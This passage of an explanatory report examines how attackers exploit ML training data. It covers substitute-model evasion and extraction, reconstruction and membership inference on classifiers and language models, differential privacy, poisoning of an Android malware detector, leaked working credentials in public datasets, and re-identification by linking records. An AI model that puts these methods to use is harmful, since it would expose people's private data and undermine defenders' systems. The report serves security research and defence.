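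The effect of the search engine varied by task. For models with strongly unbalanced classes, attacks that used Bing photographs against models trained on Google photographs did about as well as the reverse on cats and dogs. On men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models did better, perhaps because those models were less accurate. All these attacks used photographs from a different search engine than the model's training data, so they don't show how much using the same one would have added.

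In the men-and-women task, they took the attack that transferred best and tested it on models trained with only 20% of the images from one class. Passing off a member of the rare class as the common one worked whatever the class balance of the attacker's own data, but the reverse was very difficult. Fraud is the rare class among card payments, so a thief may get a fraudulent payment past the bank's model even if the share of fraud in their own data differs from the share in the bank's.

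Richards et al. and Alecci et al. both object that earlier researchers usually trained the substitute and the target on the same dataset. Those researchers therefore measured how well an attacker does with full access to the training data, usually without describing it that way. The success rates they reported can't support the claim that an attacker does as well without the data.

### When the target began as a public model

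Many developers now fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own records. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models. When the target is a fine-tuned model, the private records are only part of its training data, and the attacker can download the public model that was trained on the rest.

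Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, attacked four public speech recognition models after fine-tuning in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They used only the public version of each model to make nearly inaudible changes to recordings, then gave the altered recordings to the fine-tuned version. They sent it no queries while preparing the changes and used none of its private data. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words per hundred spoken) rose from 16.4 to 92.6. The attack still worked on models fine-tuned with up to 1,000 hours of recordings.

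Stealing the fine-tuning recordings would help an attacker little against such a target. However, the attack ruins a transcript without controlling its wording, and making the system transcribe a particular command would be harder.

Nafez and colleagues also reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8, mainly by fine-tuning on recordings they had altered to fool the public model. An earlier version of this defence failed when the attacker used the same procedure to fine-tune a substitute on their own recordings. Making the public model less useful as a substitute therefore gives the attacker a reason to look for data again, though not necessarily the target's data.

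There is similar evidence for CLIP models, which link images with text. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes how to use a collection of images to develop a single pattern that misleads many CLIP models when added to any image. Replacing one public collection with another lowered the average success rate across eight classification tasks only from 69.2% to 65.4%, and the choice of substitute models mattered more. The experiment shows that the images used to develop an attack are easy to replace. It does not test the effect of the substitutes' training data, because the substitutes were ready-made.

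### Building a substitute from the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target needs inputs but no labels. In a "data-free" attack, the attacker has no real inputs and generates artificial ones. These attacks used to take many queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists data-free attacks on one standard image task, most of which took at least a million queries and several of which took 20 million or more.

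Oliynyk and colleagues then measured how much the choice of data matters when every attacker sends the same number of queries. Their target was a classifier that labelled 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One attacker queried it with CIFAR-10's own training images, another with photographs from a related collection called CINIC-10, and a third with pictures from an image generator. The target returned only a label for each image. The table gives each substitute's fidelity, the share of test images that it and the target labelled the same way.

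| Images the attacker sent | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Similar photographs | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Generated pictures | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

The target's own images helped most when queries were scarce. They added eleven percentage points over similar photographs with 1,000 queries, but less than four with 45,000. An attacker with between 5,000 and 10,000 of the target's images could match one with 45,000 similar photographs. An attacker who has also stolen the labels may need no queries.

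Generated pictures produced a worse substitute, but with far fewer queries than before. By choosing which pictures to send, the attacker reached 78.6% fidelity with 10,000 queries, a fifth of the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set. As a defence, the researchers altered about 1% of the target's answers, but the substitute usually lost no more than one percentage point. A monitor would also have trouble picking out the queries, because they look like ordinary customers' photographs.

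An attacker with a high-fidelity substitute may still be unable to fool the target. When Oliynyk and colleagues made adversarial examples on their substitutes, only 0% to 16% transferred. They suspected that their method made changes that were too small, which is also the likely problem with the smallest changes in the MNIST experiment. Their results are good evidence that an attacker can copy a model's ordinary behaviour without its training data, but weak evidence about evasion.

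Like the attackers of PDFrate, the attacker with generated pictures had trouble forecasting how well the attack would work. The best substitute trained on unselected pictures agreed with the target on 92.9% of the generated pictures held out for testing, but on only 77.3% of real images. The attacker with CINIC-10 photographs instead underestimated the copy, because those photographs were harder to classify than the target's own.

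### How often attackers can get data or send queries

For many models, attackers don't have the easy alternatives to stealing training data that the second premise assumes. In a survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 48.1% said that outsiders could not query their model, against 39.5% who said that they could. When the researchers combined the answers to four questions, they found that a quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access to the training data, inputs, outputs or model parameters.

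The number of queries matters too. Only about 24% of respondents, including the 15.6% who set no limit, allowed outsiders 1,000 queries or more, which is the smallest number that Oliynyk and colleagues tested. About as many allowed fewer than 100. Some models accept inputs from outsiders without showing them any output. An attacker can try to fool such a model but cannot use it to label data.

Training data that is kept closed may still come from public sources. Among respondents who kept their data closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources, while 47% had taken none. An outsider who knew the sources could rebuild much of a dataset in the first group without stealing anything.

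These are practitioners' own reports from the spring and summer of 2023, and more than three-quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. Even so, an argument that assumes models are easy to query does not apply to about half of the models in the sample.

### Where other data is a poor replacement

An attacker who can't query the target has to find inputs and labels elsewhere. Collecting labeled photographs of cats and dogs takes an afternoon, but collecting labeled payments to copy the bank's detector is much harder. Suppose the thief gets 10,000 unlabeled payments from another company, and two in a thousand are fraudulent. About 20 of the payments are frauds, but the thief doesn't know which. At the same rate, the bank's own table contains about 4,000 frauds that investigators have already identified.

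The attacker may also not know which labels the target uses. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone who wants to obtain drugs has a motive to fool the model but can't query it. They could photograph faces and label them, but medicine has many competing definitions and scales of pain, so their classes might not match the hospital's. Malware classes have the same problem, because antivirus products sort malware into different families and keep revising them. A stolen part of the training data would quickly reveal the target's classes, since every labelled record names a class and gives an example of it.

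A stolen table can also reveal the model's features, which most of these experiments give the attacker from the start. Pixels are the same for everyone, and PDFrate's developers had published most of their features. Šrndić and Laskov ranked knowledge of the features as most useful to their attackers, followed by the training data. They did not test an attacker who lacked the features, because they knew of no good method for attacking without them. The bank doesn't publish its features, so a thief who copies its engineers' table gains both the features and the training data. Experiments that vary only the records therefore understate how much the theft helps an attacker.

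### Whether secrecy protects the model

If the exact data helps an attacker, keeping it secret gives the model some protection. The standard objection is that this is security through obscurity. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed the rule that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a fraud detector is weak if it works only while thieves can't see its training data.

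The attacks on PDFrate and speech recognition both support the objection. Against PDFrate, the published features and a stand-in collection were enough to cut a typical score from 100% to about 34%. In speech recognition, developers might have assumed that keeping the fine-tuned model private would protect it. Relying on the secrecy of training data is also risky because the data is hard to replace after a leak. A bank can quickly change a leaked password, but it can't replace two million past payments, and it may never learn that someone has a copy.

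Keeping the training data secret makes the attack riskier for the attacker even when it doesn't stop it. Richards and colleagues consider an attacker who has only one chance, because a failed attempt alerts the defender, and who needs a certain success rate to make the attack worthwhile. Such an attacker can't rely on average results. In their experiments on the 100-class datasets, results varied more between runs when the attacker's model and the target model had fewer classes in common, so an attacker who was unsure of the target's classes would have to allow for a bad result.

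An attacker who knows little about the target also has little guidance on which substitute to choose. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether it helps to pick a substitute that resists attacks well. Across 68 image classifiers with defences, the correlation between a substitute's resistance and the success of attacks crafted on it ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack method. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Awad and colleagues that attacks crafted on adversarially trained substitutes transfer better.

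Richards and colleagues point out that their modified attack lets an attacker estimate a lower bound on success without any of the target's records. The attacker trains two models on separate data with few classes in common, uses one to attack the other, and can expect to do at least that well against the real target. This reduces the uncertainty the attacker faces when the training data is secret. However, the estimate depends on the attacker's data resembling the target's, and the stand-in files for PDFrate show how easily an attacker can be wrong about that.

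The objection also assumes that the defender could have a robust model instead, but often they can't. PDFrate's developers had proposed adding files that imitated an expected attack to the training data. When Šrndić and Laskov tested this, it worked against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one. In one experiment by Richards and colleagues, adversarial training also left the target up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack when the attacker's model shared few classes with the target.

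The objection is right about how to test a model, but secrecy still has value. A bank that tests its detector only against attackers with stand-in data may badly overestimate how well it works, so the test should include an attacker who has the full table and knows the features. Keeping the table private forces a real thief to find labels elsewhere and to risk a card on an uncertain forecast. In Microsoft's Azure exercise, anyone could read the training data, so the attackers faced neither problem.

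## How known records strengthen inference and poisoning attacks

An attacker who has read some of the training data can often use it to work out records they haven't read, and the last few records they obtain can help far more than the first few. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of a five-person team, £52,000, so the salaries total £260,000. An attacker who knows four of them, totalling £190,000, can subtract to find that the fifth is £70,000. If they knew only three, they could work out only the combined salary of the other two people.

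### Recovering the last record from a simple model

A trained model also summarises its training data, and an attacker can do much the same subtraction with a simple model. Suppose the company fits a straight line to four employees' records to predict bonuses from years of service. It publishes the line, bonus = 1 + 2 × years, with the bonus in thousands of pounds. The attacker knows three of the four records.

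| Years | Bonus | Predicted bonus | Gap (predicted minus real) | Gap × years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | −1 | −4 |
| Total | | | −1 | −5 |

The attacker can use the two published numbers to work out the fourth employee's complete record. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, makes the gaps for all four employees add up to zero, and the gaps multiplied by years of service also add up to zero. The fourth employee's gap must therefore be +1, and their gap times their years of service must be +5, so they have served five years. The line predicts £11,000 for five years, which is £1,000 too high, so the real bonus was £10,000.

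In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) consider an attacker who has the model, knows every training record except one, and tries to recover that one. They call this attacker an informed adversary and show that the attack works on convex models, whose training can't get stuck at a point where the error is low but not the lowest possible. Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, is a convex model.

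The calculation uses the gradient again, but this time it describes how the error changes with the parameters w, not with the input. When training has reached the lowest possible error, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so

∇ℓ(missing record) = − Σ ∇ℓ(known records)

The attacker can compute the right-hand side. In logistic regression, the missing record's gradient is e·x for the feature weights and e for the constant term, where e is the predicted probability of fraud minus the label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate). Dividing e·x by e gives the features x, and the sign of e gives the label. If the bank used regularisation, the attacker also has to include the gradient of the regularisation term, which depends only on w.

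This needs very precise parameters. One payment among two million contributes a tiny part of the sum, so rounding the parameters or stopping training slightly early could hide its contribution.

### Recovering a record from a neural network

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle, Cherubin and Hayes had the attacker train a second network, called a reconstructor, to do the job:

1. The attacker collects other examples of the same kind as the missing record.
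2. For each example, they add it to the known records and train a copy of the target model on the result.
3. They train the reconstructor to take a copy's parameters as input and produce the added example as output.
4. They give the reconstructor the real target's parameters, and it produces an estimate of the missing record.

All the copies share the known records, so the differences between them come mainly from the added example. If the other records also varied, their effects would hide the effect of that example. Random starting parameters cause a similar problem unless the attacker knows them.

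The researchers tested the attack on image classifiers trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, and recovered missing images with high fidelity. An ordinary classifier's parameters can therefore hold enough information to reproduce an individual training image, even though the classifier outputs only a label.

### Whether anyone could know all the records but one

A thief is more likely to get only a block of the bank's records, such as one branch's payments, than to steal 1,999,999 payments and miss one. The informed adversary is more realistic when the dataset is small or changes slowly. Four colleagues in a five-person team can compare salaries and so know every salary but the fifth. If the bank adds a single payment and retrains the model, an analyst who has yesterday's training table knows every record but the new one.

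For most models, though, the informed adversary is a worst case for testing defences. If this attacker can't recover a record, an attacker with the same tools and fewer known records can't either. A successful reconstruction proves that the information is in the model's parameters, but an attacker who has stolen only half the records may be unable to extract it.

A more ordinary attacker knows a few facts about one person. Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Fragments to Facts*, studied this case with a language model fine-tuned on medical notes. The attacker might learn from social media that a patient has hypertension and want to know whether the patient's notes also mention osteoporosis. The attacker puts the known facts in a prompt, records the probability that the model gives to "osteoporosis", and divides it by the probability from a shadow model fine-tuned on similar notes that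 don't include this patient's. A high ratio suggests that the word comes from the patient's own notes rather than from a general link between the two conditions.

On one model, the attack found 9.5% of the conditions that were in the notes while wrongly flagging 2% of those that weren't. That isn't enough to diagnose a particular person, but it could be useful to someone screening thousands of patients. Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested an attacker who had labelled examples from the same kind of data, and found that the attacks without labels were competitive. But the attacks without labels used the shadow model, so someone still needed similar medical notes to train it.

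### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The answer alone can be sensitive. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) point out in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that someone's participation in a medical study can indicate that they have the disease being studied.

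To tell whether a record was in the training data, the attacker needs to know how a similar model would treat the record without having trained on it. The target model's confidence isn't enough, because models are also confident about easy records they weren't trained on. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) summarises a method from Shokri and colleagues, in which the attacker trains several shadow models on data like the target's. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can compare the outputs for records inside and outside the training data, and train a classifier to tell the two apart.

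The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is a stronger version in which the attacker tests one record at a time. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, and measures the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label. They convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the results in each group roughly follow a bell curve. Then they check which group the target model's result fits better.

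Suppose that for one payment, p is typically 95% when the shadow models trained on it and 60% when they didn't. These convert to log-odds of 2.94 and 0.41. The target model gives 90%, which converts to 2.20. If both groups follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.8, the target's result is about eight times as likely if it trained on the payment as if it didn't.

Known records help the attacker decide how high the ratio must be before they conclude that a record was in the data. If they have confirmed non-members, they can run them through the target model and set the cut-off so that only 1% pass. If they also have confirmed members, they can count how many pass and estimate what share of members the attack will miss. Both error rates are then measured on the target model itself, not on an imitation of it.

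Jebreel and Sánchez criticise earlier tests for setting the cut-off on the target's own labelled data, which an outsider usually doesn't have. They set it using only shadow models and assumed that at most 10% of the candidate records were members. Under these conditions, the share of positive answers that were correct often fell from nearly perfect to much lower. A thief with part of the training table has some of the information used in the earlier tests, so their results may apply better to this thief than to an outsider.

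Confirmed non-members have to resemble the members. If the thief uses payments made after the bank trained its model as non-members, the attack might detect when a payment was made instead of whether it was in the training data, because spending habits and fraud both change over time.

A thief with the bank's full training table can look up whether a payment was in it. A thief with only part of the table can confirm the payments they find, but a payment they don't find may be in the rest. If the bank fine-tuned a public model, even the full table doesn't show what data the public model was trained on.

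### How much the attacker's data matters for language models

For large language models, shadow models take a lot of compute to train, and suitable training data is hard to get. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies getting this data as the main difficulty for attacks that compare the target with a reference model, another name for a shadow model. One workaround is to train the reference model on text that the target generates.

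In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with almost ideal data and a great deal of computing power. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a shared pool of web text, so the attacker's text was of exactly the same kind as the target's.

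AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In typical training, where the model trains on each text once, AUC stayed below 0.7. Adding reference models helped less and less. Going from one to eight raised AUC by 13.3%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. The attack did better when the model trained on the same texts repeatedly. With one model, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

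Identifying a member also did not mean the attacker could extract its text from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked highest, 713 were members, but Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of them with a meaningful probability. They estimated that even the easiest one to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much a better reference model adds. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the model's training data and intermediate versions. They repeated the model's 50-billion-token mid-training stage (a token is a word or part of one) and replaced about 0.2% of the text with their own documents. They had 7,814 matched pairs of documents and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to include.

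An attacker with no reference model did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.52 to 0.57. The table shows the results with three kinds of reference, for documents the model had seen once. The last column gives the number of matched pairs the attacker needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
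| The public version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the official data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same training run without the added documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Anyone can download the public version, but retraining requires the other 99.8% of the text. The increase from 0.603 to 0.745 is therefore a fair estimate of the gain from having nearly all the training data and enough money to retrain. Banaei and colleagues describe this gain as an upper limit, because a real attacker might have to rebuild the mixture of texts from a published description. No attacker could meet the conditions in the last row, and they add little.

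Even with the ideal reference, the attack identified only 3.8% of the added documents when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, if 0.2% of the candidates are members, more than 99% of the flagged documents are false alarms.

Known non-members made a bigger difference here than the last improvement in the reference model. When the attacker had non-members of each kind of text and could set a separate cut-off for each, detection rose from 3.8% to 16.5%. It reached 52% for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Separate cut-offs helped because training on some scientific papers also made other scientific papers more probable to the model. This side effect on papers outside the training data was larger than the effect of membership itself (0.0421 against 0.0232, in average log-probability per token). An attacker without papers of the same kind for comparison could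 easily mistake one effect for the other.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what even an informed adversary can learn from a model. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one record can therefore make a result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1.

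For example, suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each earn between nothing and £100,000. Changing one salary moves the average by at most £20, so adding random noise of around £20 to the average, drawn from a Laplace distribution, gives ε = 1 and δ = 0. This barely affects anyone who wants to know the average. But an informed adversary who knows the other 4,999 salaries has to multiply the published average by 5,000 before subtracting them, which also multiplies the noise. Their estimate of the last salary will typically be off by around £100,000, the whole salary range. The same protection for the five-person team would need noise of around £20,000, so there would be little point in publishing the average.

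The guarantee holds against an informed adversary because it covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record. The adversary is trying to tell apart two such datasets, which share the known records but have different candidates for the missing one. If the adversary begins with ten equally likely candidates for the missing salary, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the published result can raise the probability of the right one from 10% to at most 23%.

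The usual way to train a machine learning model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits how much each record's gradient can affect a training step and then adds noise. Jebreel and Sánchez note that DP-SGD takes substantial extra computing and makes models less accurate, which has limited its use.

The amount of noise a developer needs depends on which attack they want to stop. If ε is 5, differential privacy lets an attacker's odds of being right grow by a factor of at most about 148. That could take an attacker guessing whether a record is in the data from 50% to 99% certainty, but an attacker trying to pick the right record from a million equally likely candidates could reach only about 0.015%. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle cite recent evidence that developers who only need to prevent reconstruction can add less noise and keep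 a more useful model. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes had also found that differential privacy could stop their informed adversary with minimal loss of accuracy.

Differential privacy protects only what M releases, so it doesn't protect people whose records a thief has copied directly from D. It still protects people whose records the thief didn't get, because the inequality holds even against an attacker who knows every other record. Differential privacy also preserves the general patterns of fraud, which the detector needs, and a thief can still train a substitute model on the stolen records.

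### Choosing what to poison

Reading the data also helps an attacker who can change a small part of it. The fraudster with fifty bank accounts can already add payments to the bank's records. With a copy of the training table, they could find the honest payments most similar to their planned fraud and make payments that fall between the two. They could also use their own model to estimate how many of these payments they would need to mislead the bank's model.

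In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps an attacker. FAIL stands for the features, algorithm and instances (training records) that the attacker knows, and for leverage, the features the attacker can change. They tested a poisoning attack called StingRay, varying each of these separately.

One of their targets was an Android malware detector. The attacker has a malicious app that the detector currently catches, and can add apps to the training data but can't choose their labels. The attacker searches the known records for harmless apps similar to the malicious one, then copies about ten of the malicious app's features into each, so that the detector will learn to associate those features with harmless apps. After each addition, the attacker retrains their own copy of the detector, stopping once it accepts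 the malicious app. In the researchers' test, most of the added apps got the harmless label the attack needs. They built these apps from ones that antivirus products still considered harmless and submitted them to a virus-scanning site, where 89% passed as harmless.

The table shows the results of 1,717 attacks at each level of knowledge.

| Apps the attacker knew | Success on the attacker's copy | Success on the target |
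|---|---|---|
| 8,514 of the target's 85,148 training apps | 69% | 27% |
| All 85,148 | 50% | 50% |
| 8,514 others of the same kind | 53% | 21% |
| 43,865 others of the same kind | 36% | 29% |

Attackers with a tenth of the real training data succeeded nearly as often as those with five times as many apps from elsewhere. Full access roughly doubled their success rate. It also let them predict how well the attack would work, as it had for the attackers of PDFrate. With a tenth of the data, they would have expected 69% of their attacks to succeed, but only 27% did.

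Knowing the training data mattered much less for attacks on an image classifier. Attackers who knew 70% of the training images succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 70% for those who knew all of them. Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping training records secret gives "limited resilience". That conclusion fits the image results better than the malware results, where secrecy cut the success rate by almost half.

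Even on images, it mattered which records the attacker had. When attackers knew 80% of the training images and supplemented them with others from the same source, their success rate fell from 69% to 62% as they added more. The researchers think this is because the attackers became more likely to base their poisoned images on ones that weren't in the target's training data. Poisoned images work by reinforcing similar images already in that data, so they have less effect when those are missing. An attacker who can read the training data knows which images it contains.

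Hiding the features protected the malware detector better than hiding the records. Attackers succeeded 3% of the time when they knew 20% of the features, and 12% of the time when they knew 60%. A copy of the engineers' table would reveal the features.

Read access can also help an attacker avoid defences. The defence Reject on Negative Impact trains the model with and without each suspicious record and discards the record if it noticeably lowers accuracy. An attacker with the training data can run the same check first and submit only records that pass. The defence reversed none of 97 successful attacks on the malware detector by attackers with full knowledge. A version that checked the effect on the misclassified app itself reversed 15%.

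Demontis and colleagues found that the target model's vulnerability and the substitute model's complexity affect how well both poisoning and evasion attacks transfer from the substitute to the target. Even an attacker who has all the training records can therefore do badly if they develop the attack on an unsuitable substitute.

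## Personal data and passwords inside training sets

The attacks described so far use stolen records to fool a model, learn from it or influence its training. Other records are worth stealing for what they contain. If one of the bank's tables includes a working password or a scan of a passport, a thief can use it straight away, even if the bank never trains a model.

Most of the evidence about personal data and passwords in training sets comes from public datasets, because outsiders can search them. Many of these datasets are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and training data.

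### Working credentials on Hugging Face

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open an account or system. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search for them in every public dataset on Hugging Face. Researchers at Truffle Security, which Ayrey runs, scanned 187 million files, or 7.6 petabytes (7.6 million gigabytes), and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. The company had earlier found 11,908 in a December 2024 archive from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found*.

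Truffle Security gains from alarming numbers because it sells tools for finding leaked credentials, such as the one described in Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026). But the count includes only credentials that the issuing service accepted, so it is harder to inflate than a count of text that looks like credentials.

Truffle Security's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* explains that the scanner looks for text in the format of a credential, then uses it to send the issuing service a simple request, such as one for the account's details. If the service accepts the request, the credential works. For AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the request looks up who the key belongs to. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity* documentation, this request needs no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly blocked it.

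The researchers could therefore test a key without opening any of the owner's files. But a key that passes the test may be unable to do anything else. Of the 3,343 AWS keys that passed, only 907 could list the account's storage areas.

To estimate what the credentials opened, the researchers checked the size and settings of databases and storage areas. These are some of the main kinds they found:

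| Credential | Number working | What it gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data in total |
| Google Cloud service keys | 8,557 | 3,811 projects |
| Mailgun keys | 5,654 | Accounts for sending email, 2,470 of them with their own domain |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | At least 51.7 terabytes in storage closed to the public |
| GitHub tokens | 349 | Code, which 223 of the tokens could change |
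| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Software packages that other people download |

Most of the databases held little data. Many had names that suggested tutorials or to-do lists. The median installation of MongoDB, a common type of database, was 2.8 megabytes, about the size of one photograph. The largest held 617.7 gigabytes.

Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys from Hugging Face and other public sources, and 88% still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2026). Among accounts whose spending was visible, the median for July 2026 was three cents, but nine accounts had spent more than $10,000. According to the company, a typical key opens an abandoned experiment that costs its owner nothing, so the owner never thinks to replace it. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a corporate AWS account. An attacker can test keys automatically and keep only the valuable ones,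 so the low value of a typical key offers little protection.

A password left in a single line of code can expose a large database. In May 2019, someone published a small program containing a database password on the code-sharing site GitHub. Dataset builders later copied the program into public collections of code, and Truffle Security found the password in four datasets. The password still gave access to a 393-gigabyte database belonging to an Indian company that verifies identities for other businesses. One part of the database held 16.1 million documents, and the records the researchers sampled had fields for unmasked identity document numbers.

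Truffle Security's follow-up, *Millions of India KYC Records Exposed by a Leaked Database Key*, corrects two claims in the original announcement. Ayrey had estimated that the exposed data covered 3.7% of the world's population. That figure comes from a claim by the Indian company's later owner that its platform had verified more than 300 million identities, and the researchers did not confirm that this database held them all. Ayrey had also written that nobody read any stored data, but in this case the researchers opened individual records to see what kinds of information they held.

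Some of the credentials grant write access. The researchers found 237 Hugging Face tokens that could be used to change content on the site, so an attacker who reads one dataset may find a token that lets them poison another.

### How a pasted key spread

Someone pasted code containing one of the AWS keys, a working key linked to a Brazilian lending company, into a chatbot on a website run by the research group LMSYS. LMSYS published the conversation in a dataset called LMSYS-Chat-1M. The conversation then appeared in other datasets on Hugging Face, and Ayrey counted about 18 mirrored copies.

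According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), visitors had to accept terms that allowed LMSYS to release their conversations, and the group made its "best efforts" to remove conversations containing personally identifiable information. But a filter for personal information can easily miss a cloud key, because the key doesn't name or describe a person. The user's consent also didn't protect the lending company, whose account the key opened.

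A key from another chat collection spread much further. *WildChat* (2024) also obtained consent and anonymised personal information, but one conversation still contained a key for Infura, a service that connects software to blockchains. Ayrey found that key in 1,131 datasets.

Academic researchers have confirmed on a smaller scale that people paste working keys into chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a search of WildCode, a collection of real conversations in which chatbots wrote code. Software flagged 209 conversations, and the researchers read them and confirmed that 111 contained real keys. Users supplied the keys in 84 of these, but there were only 34 different keys because some people repeated the same prompt. The researchers did not publish a list because some of the keys were still in use.

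Copying is common outside chat logs too. Ayrey found that 44% of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset and 19,380 of them appeared in ten or more. Nearly all of those 19,380 had passed through a few large collections of code or web text, which other developers filter and republish.

If the owner deletes a key from the place where it first leaked, every copy still works. Cancelling (revoking) the key with the service that issued it disables all the copies at once, but the owner often has no reason to know about them. Every cloud key or database login that the researchers could trace to an owner belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher.

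Code collections contain even more credentials than the June scan suggested. For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security searched The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public code projects that was assembled to train language models. In July 2026, 543,699 of the credentials it found still worked, and half of these had been public for more than two years.

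### Personal data in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Researchers released it in 2023 for training models that link images with text. The published file contains the captions and the images' web addresses, and each user runs a program to download the images.

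In April 2025, Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million images, or 0.1% of the 12.8 billion in the dataset. They used software to read text in the images and flag likely personal information, then checked the flagged items themselves because the software raised many false alarms. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

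They counted CVs and cover letters more systematically:

1. A search for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter" produced 3,634 images that they could download.
2. They removed images that were illegible, obviously fake or not job applications, which left 805.
3. They looked for each person online and kept the document only if a public profile or news article matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or university. This left 168.

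The sample was a thousandth of the collection, so the 168 documents suggest a total of about 168,000. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The number of real people's CVs is probably higher, because the search was mainly in English and left out anyone without a public profile. Some of the documents disclosed a disability, the result of a background check or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

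CommonPool's publishers had warned that it was very likely to contain sensitive data, and their download program blurs faces by default. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 of the images. It found a human face in 854 of them where the publishers' detector had found none. At that rate, the full collection has 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the missed faces were small, so many would be hard to recognise. But users can switch the blurring off, and the coordinates used for blurring can also help someone extract the faces.

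### Identifying people by linking datasets

Removing names and document numbers doesn't always make a record anonymous. An attacker can compare the record with a second dataset that contains names and look for a person whose details match.

Suppose the bank replaces its customers' names with numbers before training its fraud detector. A thief copies the table, which includes these three customers:

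| Customer | 3 May | 9 May | 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | Café | Cinema | Fertility clinic |
| 5208 | Café | Supermarket | Petrol station |
| 6390 | Bookshop | Cinema | Supermarket |

The thief knows that Anna is one of the three customers, and Anna has posted photographs online from the café on 3 May and the cinema on 9 May. Each photograph matches two customers, but only customer 4471 matches both. The thief therefore learns that Anna visited the clinic, which she never posted about.

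The same method works on large tables because each extra detail rules out most of the remaining strangers. Suppose there are N other customers, and each has a probability q of fitting any one detail by chance. If the details are independent, the expected number of strangers who fit all m of them is

N × qᵐ

With 500,000 customers and q = 0.1, about five strangers on average would match all five details known to an attacker, but only 0.005 would match eight. An attacker who knows eight such details can therefore be almost certain that a matching record belongs to the right person, if that person is in the table.

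The classic demonstration used film ratings from Netflix. In October 2006, the company offered a $1 million prize for a better way to recommend films and published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, as training data for contestants.

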